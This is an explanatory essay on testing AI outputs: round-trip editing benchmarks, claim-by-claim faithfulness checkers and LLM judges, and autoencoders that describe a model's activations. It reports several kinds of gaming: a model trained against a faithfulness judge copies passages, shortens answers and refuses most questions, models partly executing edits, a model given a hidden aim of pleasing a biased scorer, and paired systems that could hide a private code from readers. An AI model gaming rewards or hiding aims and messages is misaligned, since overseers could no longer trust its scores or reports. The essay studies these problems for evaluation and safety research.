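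For every domain, Laban and colleagues wrote a program that extracts the content of a document and scores the reconstruction against the original from 0 to 100 per cent. For recipes, ingredients and steps each count for 40 per cent of the score and tips for 20. Changing 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 grams lowers it a lot. To check that a program was sensitive enough, they removed parts of a document and required the score to fall at least in proportion to the amount removed.

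Laban and colleagues also compared these domain scores with general-purpose measures, including embeddings. Embeddings tended to score damaged documents highly because the documents still resembled the originals. The best alternative was a rating from GPT 5.4, but its rank correlation with the domain scores was only 0.47 on documents of roughly the right length. This shows only that the measures disagree, since there was no third standard to judge between them. Still, a program that reads the quantity of butter is easier to trust on that quantity than a general measure of similarity.

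The main experiment ran 19 models through ten round trips, or 20 editing steps, with each round trip starting from the document the previous one produced. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, the leading models in the test, finished with scores of 80.9, 73.1 and 71.5 per cent, an average loss of about 25 per cent. Across all 19 models, the average loss was about half.

Scores differed widely between domains, which the averages don't show. On Python code, 17 of the 19 models preserved the content almost perfectly. But Laban and colleagues require a score of 98 per cent before they call a model ready for delegated work, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in only 11 of the 52 domains. Models generally did better on repetitive, structured files than on ordinary prose.

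The kind of damage also varied by model. Laban and colleagues estimated how much of the loss came from missing content by counting items before and after. If a ledger of 100 entries comes back with 90 and scores 70 per cent, they attribute 10 points of the loss to deletion and the other 20 to corruption of the remaining entries. By this measure, deletion caused 70 to 73 per cent of the loss for the weakest models, but only 22 to 27 per cent for Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet. If a model dropped five entries and invented five others, the count would not change, so all of the loss would be classed as corruption. Corruption is harder for a user to notice than deletion, which shortens the document.

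These figures describe models available by March 2026, and newer ones may well do better. The November 2024 version of GPT 4o scored 14.7 per cent, while GPT 5.4, sixteen months later, scored 71.5 per cent.

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test that does not measure task completion or user satisfaction. It adds that commercial systems can reduce the losses with verification loops and specialised tools, but gives no figures. In the original experiment, Laban and colleagues gave four models basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code, and the models lost an average of 6 more points than they did without the tools.

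### Predicting long workflows from short tests

After one round trip, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a score of 96.8 per cent. If every later trip had preserved the same share of what was left, the score after ten would have been

$$0.968^{10} \approx 0.72$$

or 72 per cent, well below the actual 80.9. The same calculation is too pessimistic for the other models below.

| Model | After one round trip | Predicted after ten | Actual after ten |
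|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72% | 80.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 55% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 56% | 71.5% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 41% | 48.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 39% | 64.1% |

If GPT 5.4 had lost content at a constant rate, it would have kept about 5 per cent after fifty round trips, but it kept 58.7 per cent.

Uneven losses are probably part of the reason. Suppose 27 per cent of documents lose 12 per cent of their remaining content on every trip, and the others lose nothing. The average score is then 96.8 per cent after one trip and 80.5 after ten, close to Gemini's actual results. The real pattern must be messier, but the losses were certainly concentrated. Critical failures, which Laban and colleagues define as drops of at least 10 points in a single round trip, accounted for 86 per cent of Gemini's total loss, and 38 per cent of its runs had at least one.

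The decline is also slower when tasks repeat. When Laban and colleagues repeated a single task ten times, GPT 5.4 kept nearly 90 per cent of the content, compared with 67 per cent when the tasks varied. Most environments in the benchmark had fewer than ten tasks, so some tasks were repeated. A real workflow with twenty different edits might therefore do more damage than the benchmark measures.

A score of 96.8 per cent on the short test makes the model look safer for long jobs than it is, but compounding the loss would overestimate the later damage. A short test doesn't reliably rank the models either, since GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 began less than half a point apart and finished almost 16 points apart. Results on small documents also don't carry over to large ones. In a separate test that varied document length, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4 per cent after ten round trips with 1,000 tokens and 59.9 per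 cent with 10,000.

### Errors that cancel

One of the accounting tasks is to convert a ledger's amounts into euros and then back. Suppose the correct rate is 0.90 euros to the dollar, but the model uses 0.80. A payment of 200 dollars becomes 160 euros instead of 180. When converting back, the model divides by 0.80 and recovers exactly 200 dollars. If it uses the same wrong rate throughout, the reconstruction scores 100 per cent even though every amount in the euro ledger is wrong.

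In general, if the correct rate is k and the model uses r in both directions, then

$$F(x) = rx, \qquad G(y) = \frac{y}{r}, \qquad G(F(x)) = x$$

for any r other than zero. The round trip tests whether the two rates agree and provides no information about k.

Laban and colleagues assume that such cancellations are very unlikely, because LLMs behave partly at random and do not systematically undo their own errors. That is reasonable for random errors. If a model picked the wrong rate in 5 per cent of sessions, independently each time, it would do so in both sessions of a round trip only once in 400 round trips. But a model that has learned an outdated rate may use it every time, even in separate sessions, because both use the same model. The first session may also write its rate into the converted ledger, which makes it available in the second.

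Laban and colleagues support their assumption by reporting that low scores consistently matched real damage when they inspected the documents. This is good evidence that the benchmark rarely gives a sound reconstruction a low score, but it is little help in judging how often errors cancel out and produce high scores. To find those, someone would have to inspect the converted ledgers from round trips that passed. Using another company's model for the return journey would catch an error peculiar to the first model, but not a wrong rate that both had learned or that the ledger itself contained.

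### Copying and half-finished edits

A model can pass a round-trip test by doing nothing. If it is asked to convert a ledger from dollars to euros and then back, and returns the ledger unchanged both times, the reconstruction is perfect. It could also append a euro version to the original and later delete it. Laban and colleagues excluded tasks that a model could complete just by adding material, but a model might still ignore its instructions.

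To find out how often this happened, they had GPT 5.4 examine 12,409 editing steps from across the range of scores. For each step, it received the instruction and the document before and after the edit, and chose one of eight categories, such as fully executed, partially executed, superficial or not executed. It judged that the models had carried out at least part of the instruction in 93.8 per cent of steps. The figure was still 82.3 per cent for steps with round-trip scores below 20 per cent, so most of the very low scores came from failed attempts rather than refusals.

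Outright copying was therefore rare, but partial execution accounted for 16.7 per cent of all steps and 9.5 per cent of those from round trips that scored 98 per cent or more. A model that converts the payments in a ledger but leaves out the reimbursements has less to reverse, so it may score better. Laban and colleagues accept that their results may therefore slightly overstate the models' abilities.

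This check doesn't cover the wrong exchange rate, because GPT 5.4 judged whether a model had attempted the task, not whether the result was correct. A ledger converted at 0.80 would count as fully executed. Laban and colleagues chose to judge attempts because they had found in a small trial that correctness was harder to judge.

Copying would become a more serious problem if developers trained models on these round trips. Laban and colleagues suggest that DELEGATE-52 could be used for such training, but warn that a model might learn to leave documents unchanged or to carry along a copy of the original. They propose rewarding instruction-following as well as preservation.

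### Which step went wrong

A failed round trip is ambiguous too, because the error may come from the translation back. In an example from Somers, Babelfish translated "Select this link to look at our home page" into quite acceptable Italian, but translated the Italian back as "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page". A user who saw only the English would have rejected a usable translation.

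Laban and colleagues likewise can't tell from a low score whether the damage occurred in the first edit or the second. This matters less for their purpose than for a translator's, because the model makes both edits and an error in either harms a user who relies on it for a series of changes. Someone who publishes the Italian page uses the back-translation only as a test. Translating the same Italian back with several other systems would help locate the error. If only one of them garbles the sentence, that system is probably at fault, and if they all garble it in the same place, the Italian is worth checking.

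A model can do badly on a round-trip test because the test itself is faulty. Before the main experiment, Laban and colleagues tried all 2,125 editing tasks with two models, five times each. When both models did badly, an LLM classified the cause as a mistake by the model, a fault in the scoring program or an instruction that no model could reverse. The researchers then repaired the scoring program and rewrote or deleted the faulty instructions.

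The small image experiment by Laban and colleagues seems more vulnerable to this problem. Nine image models edited six photographs, and none scored above 65 per cent after one round trip or much above 30 per cent after ten. They conclude that image models degrade their material far more severely than text models do. But the edits included repainting a photograph in the style of Van Gogh and then undoing the change in a new session. A good imitation of Van Gogh leaves out much of the photograph's fine detail, so even an ideal editor could not restore it. Some of the loss must come from the tasks, and the image scores also use a different measure of similarity from the text scores.

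### Describing code and writing it again

A round-trip test of computer code can use a description in ordinary language as the intermediate output. In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024) ask an LLM to describe a few lines of a program, then ask it to write those lines again from the description. Their measure, round-trip correctness, is whether the new code keeps the meaning of the old. Any existing code can serve as a test case, without a skilled programmer having to prepare a model answer.

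Code also allows a better comparison than most text does. Two programs can look quite different and do the same thing, so a tester can run both on the same inputs and compare what they return. If x is the original code, y a description and x′ the new code, the expected score is

$$R(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[\mathrm{sim}(x', x)\right]$$

where the first average covers the descriptions that the model might write for x, and the second the programs that it might write from each description. If five of ten new programs behave like the original, the estimate is 0.5. As with translation, this score belongs to the pair of steps. A clear description followed by clumsy programming gets the same mark as a vague description followed by a lucky guess.

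Guessing is a particular danger because the model sees the rest of the file when it writes the new code. Suppose the original function finds leap years, and the description reads "returns true if the year is divisible by four", which is wrong for 1900 because that was not a leap year. If the surrounding file calls the function "is_leap_year", a competent model may correct the error by supplying the rule about centuries from memory, and the new code will pass every test. One can measure this effect by having the model write the code again with a blank description. If the score hardly falls, the description contributed little, whether or not it was accurate.

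A description can also pass the round-trip test without being useful to a reader. One that recites the code line by line contains everything the second step needs to regenerate the code, much as a copy would, but it saves a person no effort. A helpful summary may fail because it leaves things out, just as a correct map failed under CycleGAN's cycle loss.

### Rewarding captions that restore the picture

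A round-trip test of an image caption feeds the caption to a text-to-image model and compares the generated picture with the original. The closer the match, the higher the caption's score, which a developer can use as a reward in training. The test needs no human-written captions for those images. A caption that leaves out a prominent dog should score lower, because the generated picture probably won't contain one.

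Probability theory gives a more exact account of what such a reward favours. Let x be the picture, c a caption and d a detail that the captioner might add. Assume an ideal drawing model, which produces every picture with its true probability given the caption, and let the reward be the logarithm of the probability that it draws x. By Bayes' rule, adding the detail changes the reward by

$$\log p(x \mid c, d) - \log p(x \mid c) = \log \frac{p(d \mid x, c)}{p(d \mid c)}$$

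The numerator is the probability that the detail is true given the picture and the caption, and the denominator is its probability given the caption alone. The reward therefore rises whenever the picture makes the detail more likely, even if the detail remains doubtful.

Suppose a captioner must describe a blurred photograph of a brown dog as either "a dog" or "a spaniel". One in eight dogs in the collection is a spaniel, but half of the dogs that look like this one are. The original picture is therefore four times (0.5/0.125) as probable given "a spaniel" as given "a dog", so the reward favours "a spaniel" even though that caption will be wrong half the time. For a detail whose probability rises from 1 to 10 per cent once the picture is seen, the increase is tenfold and the reward is even larger, but the detail is wrong nine times in ten.

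The formula also distinguishes the two kinds of error in the travel bookings described earlier. A detail that the picture contradicts, such as "a cat", is less probable once the picture is known, so the ratio falls below one and the captioner is penalized. A detail that the picture has no bearing on, such as the dog's name, leaves the ratio at one, so the captioner can invent a name without penalty, just as the hotel description could include an invented farmers' market.

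A real drawing model is far from ideal, and developers would usually compare the two pictures with a similarity measure instead of calculating these probabilities. If that measure ignores a dog's breed, the captioner's guess at the breed doesn't affect its score. If the captioner and the drawing model train together, they could also develop a private code, such as the swap of "left" and "right" described earlier. Training the drawing model on ordinary captions first and then keeping it fixed makes this much harder. It doesn't remove the bonus for plausible guesses, which would remain even if the drawing model were perfect.

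## Comparing generated text with its source claim by claim

Someone who can read both the input and the output can compare them directly instead of attempting a round trip. This works for summaries of articles, letters based on patients' notes and answers based on retrieved documents. It doesn't require a reference summary, because the source determines what a faithful output may contain. The usual method is to compare the texts one claim at a time, since a long summary can get an important detail wrong even if nearly all the others are right.

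### A worked example

Suppose the source has three sentences: "A burst pipe forced the town library to close on 3 March. The water damaged about 400 books, most of them for children. The council expects to finish the repairs in June."

A model summarises it as follows: "A burst pipe closed the town library on 3 March and damaged about 400 books. The council expects to finish the repairs in June, at a cost of £50,000."

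A person or program splits the summary into claims that can each be true or false separately. For each claim, the checker finds the relevant passages in the source and decides whether they support the claim.

| Claim | Relevant passage | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A burst pipe closed the town library. | First sentence | Supported |
| The library closed on 3 March. | First sentence | Supported |
| Water from the pipe damaged about 400 books. | First and second sentences | Supported |
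| The council expects to finish repairing the library in June. | First and third sentences | Supported |
| The repairs will cost £50,000. | None | Unsupported |

The last step is to combine the verdicts. Let v be 1 for a supported claim and 0 for an unsupported one. Two common scores for n claims are

$$S_{share} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i, \qquad S_{strict} = \min_i v_i$$

If the source supports four of a summary's five claims, the summary can be scored in two ways. *HalluScan* (2026) uses the share of supported claims, which is 4/5 or 80 per cent. The other method gives a score of 0, because it counts the whole summary as unfaithful if any claim is unsupported.

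The share depends on how finely the checker splits the text. If it had treated each sentence as one claim, the same summary would have scored 50 per cent. The strict score would still be 0, but it is more sensitive to the checker's mistakes. If a checker wrongly rejects 5 per cent of supported claims, independently of one another, it will reject a summary whose ten claims are all supported about 40 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

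Splitting text into claims can also remove the context needed to check them. A checker can't verify "It closed on 3 March" without replacing "it" with "the library". Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, collected statements from 14 benchmarks and used a language model to discard those that were ambiguous or unverifiable when read alone. The model discarded about 42 per cent of the statements, including "This is not considered overpopulation."

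Evidence is harder to find when it is spread across the source. The second sentence of the source does not identify the water as coming from the pipe, so a checker that compared the claim with one sentence at a time might reject it. Jing and colleagues used a checker that could read only 512 tokens, so they cut long sources into overlapping segments, scored the output against each one and kept the highest score. This works only when one segment contains all the evidence, so it fails when a claim combines facts from opposite ends of the document.

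### Three ways to reach a verdict

An entailment model classifies a claim as following from a source passage, contradicting it, or doing neither. The claim about the £50,000 would do neither, whereas a claim that the library closed in May would contradict the passage. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) credits Falke and colleagues (2019) with first using such models to check summaries. They found that models trained on the standard entailment datasets performed poorly on this task. Developers later trained models specifically for checking, and some are small enough to run on every output with little compute.

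Entailment models can miss an invented claim when it stays close to the topic of the source. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) give an example from golf in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*. In the source, players equalled a record with five holes-in-one in a day, and Camilo Villegas made two of them. According to the summary, Villegas tied the record with his two. Nearly every word has a counterpart in the source, but the record was for the day's total.

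Question-answering methods generate questions, answer them from the source and from the summary, and compare the answers. "When did the library close?" gets the answer "3 March" from both texts. "How much will the repairs cost?" gets "£50,000" from the summary and no answer from the source, which exposes the invention. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*, describe several systems of this kind, including QAGS, FEQA and QuestEval. All of them depend on one model to generate the questions and another to answer them. If the first generates no question about the cost, the invention goes undetected, and if the second gives a wrong answer from the source, a correct claim looks wrong. These methods also work better for facts stated in the text than for conclusions that a reader has to infer.

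A language-model judge is a general-purpose LLM instructed to check the output against the source, usually giving its reasons. It can combine information from distant passages and make inferences that smaller models can't, but it costs more to run. It also draws on knowledge from outside the source. The judge in *HalluScan*, for example, may use general knowledge as well as the source, so it could accept a true statement that the source does not contain.

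### How often the checkers are right

Ding and colleagues built a benchmark called VeriGray from 412 summaries, some of them written by GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. Two graduate students labelled each of the 2,044 sentences, and about 15 per cent were unfaithful. Even in GPT-5's summaries, about 6 per cent were. The table shows how well several models identified the unfaithful sentences, excluding sentences whose status was uncertain. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faithful sentences that the checker accepts and the share of unfaithful ones that it flags, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

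| Checker | Balanced accuracy | Unfaithful sentences flagged | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with relevant web pages | 83.6% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5 | 82.5% | 71.0% | 69.8% |
| Lynx 70B, trained for checking | 66.1% | 38.7% | 54.2% |
| MiniCheck 7B, trained for checking | 60.8% | 25.7% | 55.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60.4% | 21.3% | 90.1% |

The test contained about 300 unfaithful sentences. GPT-5 missed nearly 90 of them and wrongly flagged about as many faithful ones. Its score may also be slightly inflated, because Ding and colleagues had used GPT-5 and four other models to find labels that needed rechecking. DeepSeek-V3's flags were nearly always correct, but it missed almost four-fifths of the unfaithful sentences.

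A checker of this quality can still save a person work. The sentences that GPT-5 with web pages classified as explicitly supported make up more than 60 per cent of the text, and fewer than 4 per cent of them are unfaithful. A user could accept those sentences and read only the rest.

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, compared checking a summary claim by claim with judging it as a whole. Averaged over four collections, GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was 73.0 per cent when it checked separate claims and 76.6 or 77.4 per cent, depending on the prompt, when it judged whole summaries. The two methods used different prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting. Splitting makes it easier to see which claim failed, but these results show that it doesn't guarantee better verdicts.

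FaithBench, the most difficult of the four collections, contains articles chosen because earlier checkers had disagreed about their summaries. No judge working without examples exceeded 68.8 per cent on it. When Tamber and colleagues gave o3-mini nine other human-annotated summaries of the same article, it reached 84.0 per cent, but it still missed 74 of the 396 summaries with unwanted errors. This method is useful for ranking new models on articles that already have annotated summaries, but it cannot be used on a new document that has none.

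### Whether the human labels are right

All these scores measure agreement with human labels, which can be wrong. Seo and colleagues used four language models to find suspicious labels in a set of 1,749 statements, then had two people check each of the 344 that remained after screening. They concluded that 6.7 per cent of the labels in the full set were wrong and another 9.1 per cent were ambiguous. The two people initially agreed on only 52.4 per cent of the cases they checked, although these were the difficult ones. After the corrections, MiniCheck fell from second to fifth among nine models.

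Some mistakes in human labels are systematic. Many benchmarks ask people for one verdict on a whole summary and assume that they marked it unfaithful if any sentence was. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested this assumption in *Averaging Bias* by having five language models score every sentence separately. On two of four benchmarks, the human verdicts correlated better with the average of the sentence scores than with the minimum, with all five models. On the other two, this was true for three of the five.

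Inaccurate judges could produce the same pattern, because one false alarm changes the minimum far more than the average. To rule this out, the researchers had 492 sentences labelled by hand. Their best judge disagreed with these labels on 10 to 14 per cent of sentences, and every judge was accurate enough for their test. A reviewer also checked 78 sentences that all five judges had flagged in summaries people had called faithful, and confirmed an error in 61. A checker that tolerates one false sentence in an otherwise good summary may therefore agree with people more often than one that correctly rejects it.

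### What the comparison misses

The sentence "The water damaged about 400 books" would score 100 per cent as a summary of the library story, although it leaves out that the library closed. To detect omissions, a checker has to take claims or questions from the source and see whether the summary contains or answers them. But a good summary leaves out most of its source, so somebody has to decide which facts matter.

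Some judges mistake incompleteness for unfaithfulness. Jing and colleagues asked GPT-4 to score 1,393 individual sentences from outputs they considered correct. It gave 6.8 per cent the lowest possible score, mainly because a sentence on its own didn't cover everything in the source. Llama 3.1 8B marked down a correct description of a holiday property for not mentioning the stove.

Claim-by-claim checking also misses misleading emphasis, which comes from how the claims are combined. Suppose a longer version of the library story mentions that the council cut its maintenance budget in January, but attributes the burst pipe to frost. A summary could read, "The council cut its maintenance budget in January. In March, a pipe burst at the library." The source supports both sentences, yet a reader would probably conclude that the cut caused the leak.

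Claims that are true but absent from the source are also hard to judge. In one of Ding and colleagues' examples, the source mentions that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected six green jackets, and the summary states that he won the Masters Tournament six times. Readers who know that the winner receives a green jacket would call this faithful, but others would call it invented. About 9 per cent of the sentences in VeriGray needed such outside knowledge. Ding and colleagues gave them a separate label, which is better than forcing annotators to guess how much knowledge to allow.

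How to treat claims that go beyond the source depends on what the user wants to know. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) examines 900 answers to general-knowledge questions. When the aim was to find false answers, most of the errors in labels based on strict agreement with a reference were rejections of correct answers that went beyond the reference. In a summary of a patient's notes, however, a plausible diagnosis missing from the notes should count as an error even if it later proves right.

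Finally, the judge can share the generator's mistakes, and adding a second judge doesn't help if it misreads the same sentence in the same way. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence. In that study, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked summaries from two older benchmarks, and two people then reviewed 141 cases in which the models and the original label did not all agree.

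In 84 of those cases, both models contradicted the original label, and the reviewers agreed with the models 70 times. In 13 of the other 14, both models had accepted a summary that the reviewers considered unfaithful. The true number of shared errors is probably higher, because nobody reviewed summaries on which both models and the original label agreed. The reviewers also saw the models' reasons before deciding, which may have swayed them.

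Models can also favour their own outputs when they act as judges. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) reports that they rated their own outputs 3.23 per cent higher on average than those of other models, and therefore combines several judges. Using several judges dilutes any one model's preference for itself, but it doesn't correct a misreading that all the judges share. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) kept the original test questions but replaced the judges, so a model's score could differ between the two leaderboards even if its answers stayed the same.

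### Testing the judge

A planted-error test inserts a known error into a correct output to see whether the judge finds it. Jing and colleagues had GPT-4o alter or add a fact in each correct sentence. Claude 3 Haiku scored the correct versions almost perfectly, so a test using only those would have made it look like an excellent judge, but it consistently failed to mark down the altered ones. In one case, it gave full marks to a sentence describing several changes to a reservation when the source recorded none.

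Haznitrama and Oh (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*, applied a broader set of tests to judges of translated dialogue. They took 5,624 scenes from film and television subtitles in Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean. For each scene, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote about 16 yes-or-no criteria covering the literal meaning, the speaker's intention and tone, and social conventions such as politeness. The criteria start from what the translation should preserve, so they can detect omissions as well as additions. Before choosing a judge to apply them, Haznitrama and Oh tested three candidates in four ways:

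- They removed the evidence needed to assess a criterion, to see whether the judge still answered yes.
- They reworded criteria without changing their meaning, and counted how many verdicts changed.
- They reversed the expected answer. For example, "Does the translation use polite speech?" could become "Does the translation fail to use polite speech?" A judge that tends to answer yes will get the second version wrong.
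- They planted violations of particular criteria and measured how often the judge noticed.

| Judge | Evidence removed | Verdicts changed by rewording | Accuracy lost when the answer was reversed | Sensitivity to planted violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Passed | 2.2% | 6.1 points | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | Passed | 3.0% | 23.7 points | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Passed | 2.7% | 58.0 points | 0.81 |

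DeepSeek's accuracy fell from 96.6 to 38.6 per cent when the expected answer was reversed, although it did about as well as Gemini on the other three tests. "Yes" always meant success in the study's checklists, so a judge inclined to agree would have inflated every system's score. Haznitrama and Oh rejected DeepSeek and chose Gemini, even though GPT-5.4 was better at finding planted violations. Gemini's sensitivity was 0.81, so it missed about one violation in five. All three judges detected violations of social conventions less often than errors of literal meaning.

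Gemini agreed with human annotators on 75.4 per cent of verdicts, compared with 69.2 per cent for GPT-5.4 on the same items. The annotators agreed with one another 69 to 77 per cent of the time in the three languages for which Haznitrama and Oh report agreement. The annotators knew only the language of the translation and did not see the original, so their verdicts are weak evidence about whether the translation preserved the original's meaning.

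Haznitrama and Oh also conclude that Gemini did not favour its own translations, because its scores for them were within 2.4 points of those from two other judges. However, Gemini scored translations by two weaker models 10 to 22 points lower than the other judges did. It may be stricter with poor translations, but a judge that was strict with all translations except its own would produce similar scores, so the comparison does not show whether Gemini favours its own translations.

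### When the judge becomes a reward

A judge that works well on ordinary outputs may fail once developers train a model to satisfy it. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied models that answer questions from retrieved passages, with the share of supported sentences as the reward. The easiest way to raise this share is to copy. If ρ is the proportion of sentences copied from the passages, and the source supports a share s_c of copied sentences and s_a of those the model writes itself, the reward is

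$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

In one set of human labels, 1.9 per cent of copied sentences were unsupported, compared with 12.2 per cent of other sentences. At those rates, increasing the share of copied sentences from 20 to 80 per cent raises the reward from 89.9 to 96.0 per cent without making the model's own sentences any more reliable.

Training had this effect on the model Qwen3.5-9B. Its reward rose from 87.1 to 98.9 per cent, and the share of words copied from the passages rose from 38.8 to 72.8 per cent. The average answer shrank from 74 words to 14. Agreement with the known correct answers, which the reward did not measure, fell from 45.5 to 27.6 per cent. Someone who looked only at the judge's score would have thought the model had become almost perfectly faithful.

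Penalising copying led the model to other shortcuts. The copied share fell to 11.8 per cent, but the model declined to answer 64.5 per cent of questions, up from 6.1 per cent before training. It also wrote more sentences that the judge accepts but that tell the reader nothing new, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. A penalty for moving too far from the original model held copying near its old level, but refusals more than doubled and the answers became shorter.

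Pham and colleagues then changed the reward so that a sentence was rewarded only if the passages supported it, the model had not copied it and the question did not already imply it. They tested the result with checkers that were not used in training, including one from a different model family. Across 20 combinations of model and question collection, the median error rate in sentences that were not copied fell by 38 per cent, and the number of such sentences that were supported rose by 46 per cent. Human annotators confirmed the fall in errors. However, two language-model judges that compared whole answers rated the new answers only about as good as the original model's.

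## Describing a language model's internal activations in words

Someone who doubts a claim in a summary can check it against the source, but nobody can check a description of a language model's internal state by reading that state. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, each list contains 3,584 numbers. These numbers hold what the model has extracted from the text so far and affect what it writes next, but a person can't tell what they represent by looking at them.

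An English description of a language model's activations would be useful, especially in safety testing, where developers want to know whether a model has recognised a test without saying so. But nobody has a correct description to compare it with. A reader can check some claims, such as that the text is about Korean history, against the text the model was processing, but has no source for checking whether the model was planning a rhyme or had recognised a test.

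### A round trip through English

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, trained a system to write such descriptions by rewarding successful round trips. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe its two parts, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token of a fixed prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation, reads those paragraphs and outputs a new list of numbers. If h is the activation, z the text, AV the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor, training reduces the average squared distance between the original and its reconstruction:

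$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)}\|h - AR(z)\|_2^2$$

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which compares this error with the error from always guessing the mean activation, h̄:

$$FVE = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\|h - \bar{h}\|_2^2}$$

If guessing the mean gives an average squared error of 0.5 and the reconstruction gives 0.2, the fraction of variance explained is 0.6. A perfect reconstruction would score 1.

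This loss is one half of CycleGAN's cycle loss, with no discriminator. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that it doesn't require the text to be readable or to mean anything related to the activation. Like CycleGAN's loss, it therefore allows consistent swaps, such as always writing "cat" for "dog".

The text tends to keep its ordinary meaning mainly because of how training begins. Without preparation, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, because it had never received an activation as input. In some early runs, the text became garbled even as the fraction of variance explained increased. The researchers therefore gave both the verbalizer and the reconstructor a warm start. They cut passages off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They then trained the verbalizer to write these summaries from the activations,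 and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. Claude had seen the passages but not the activations, so its summaries were informed guesses. After the warm start, the fraction of variance explained was typically 0.3 to 0.4.

The next stage uses reinforcement learning because gradients of the reconstruction error can't pass back through a discrete choice of words. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several texts for the same activation, and training makes the ones with below-average error more likely. If four texts give errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the first two become more likely and the other two less likely. A separate penalty limits how far the verbalizer's word choices drift from a reference model's. The reconstructor trains at the same time, by ordinary regression from the new texts to the activations. The finished systems explained 60%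 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

In *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, Chalnev independently developed a very similar method for the open model Qwen3-8B. After a warm-up on about 50,000 examples and 4,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the descriptions could be used to pick out the right activation from among 1,000 in 95.7 per cent of cases. But they could still get details wrong, as when a text about Alice giving apples to Bob led to a description of Sarah giving away marbles.

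Chalnev also compared the descriptions with linear probes, simple classifiers trained on raw activations to answer one question each, and found that the descriptions left out information that the activations contained. A probe could tell whether a text was in a given language 99.5 per cent of the time. An LLM that read the descriptions was right 50.7 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing, and 78.5 per cent after Chalnev added multilingual text to the training data. For multiplications with two-digit answers, the description never contained the exact answer in 50 attempts, although a probe recovered the answer's first digit every time.

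The opposite error is harder to detect. A verbalizer that picks up "4 × 7" from an activation could work out 28 itself and include it in the description, even if the model under study had not yet computed it. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports a similar difficulty with activation oracles, which are LLMs trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Many of their apparent successes came from paraphrasing the text around the activation.

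### Tasks with known answers

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues devised five tasks in which they knew something that an activation should contain, and checked whether the explanations revealed it. Scores improved during training for all three Claude models they studied, though some gains were small, such as the rise from 83 to 86 per cent on a classification task by the system for Claude Opus 4.6. That system explained less of the variance than the other two but scored highest on four of the five tasks, so a better reconstruction score does not show which system is more informative when the models differ. The researchers acknowledged that an LLM with the full text would probably do well on all five tasks. They used the tasks to track progress during training and did not claim that the tasks required access to activations.

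A harder test is to plant a secret in the model. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used models fine-tuned to conceal a particular word. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of the fine-tuned version and had a verbalizer describe the difference. This recovered the secret word for most of the models. This is good evidence that a verbalizer can find a known kind of content in activations that people can't read, although a single word is much simpler than a plan or a suspicion.

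Anthropic tried something closer to a real investigation, using a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to have dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. All the habits served a hidden aim of pleasing a scoring program whose biases the model had learned about. An AI agent acting as auditor had to find that aim. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors that could use explanations of the model's activations but not the training data succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent for auditors that had other tools.

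### Looking for a hidden code

Because the two parts train together, they could develop a private code in the text, as CycleGAN hid photographs in its maps. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such a code by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French, then measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. These changes keep the meaning but should break a code that depends on particular words or on the order of the points.

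The changes caused only small losses, and the losses did not grow during training. Shortening an explanation to two or three sentences or removing its contradictions caused much larger losses. These larger losses are weak evidence of a code, because both edits also remove information that an honest reader would use.

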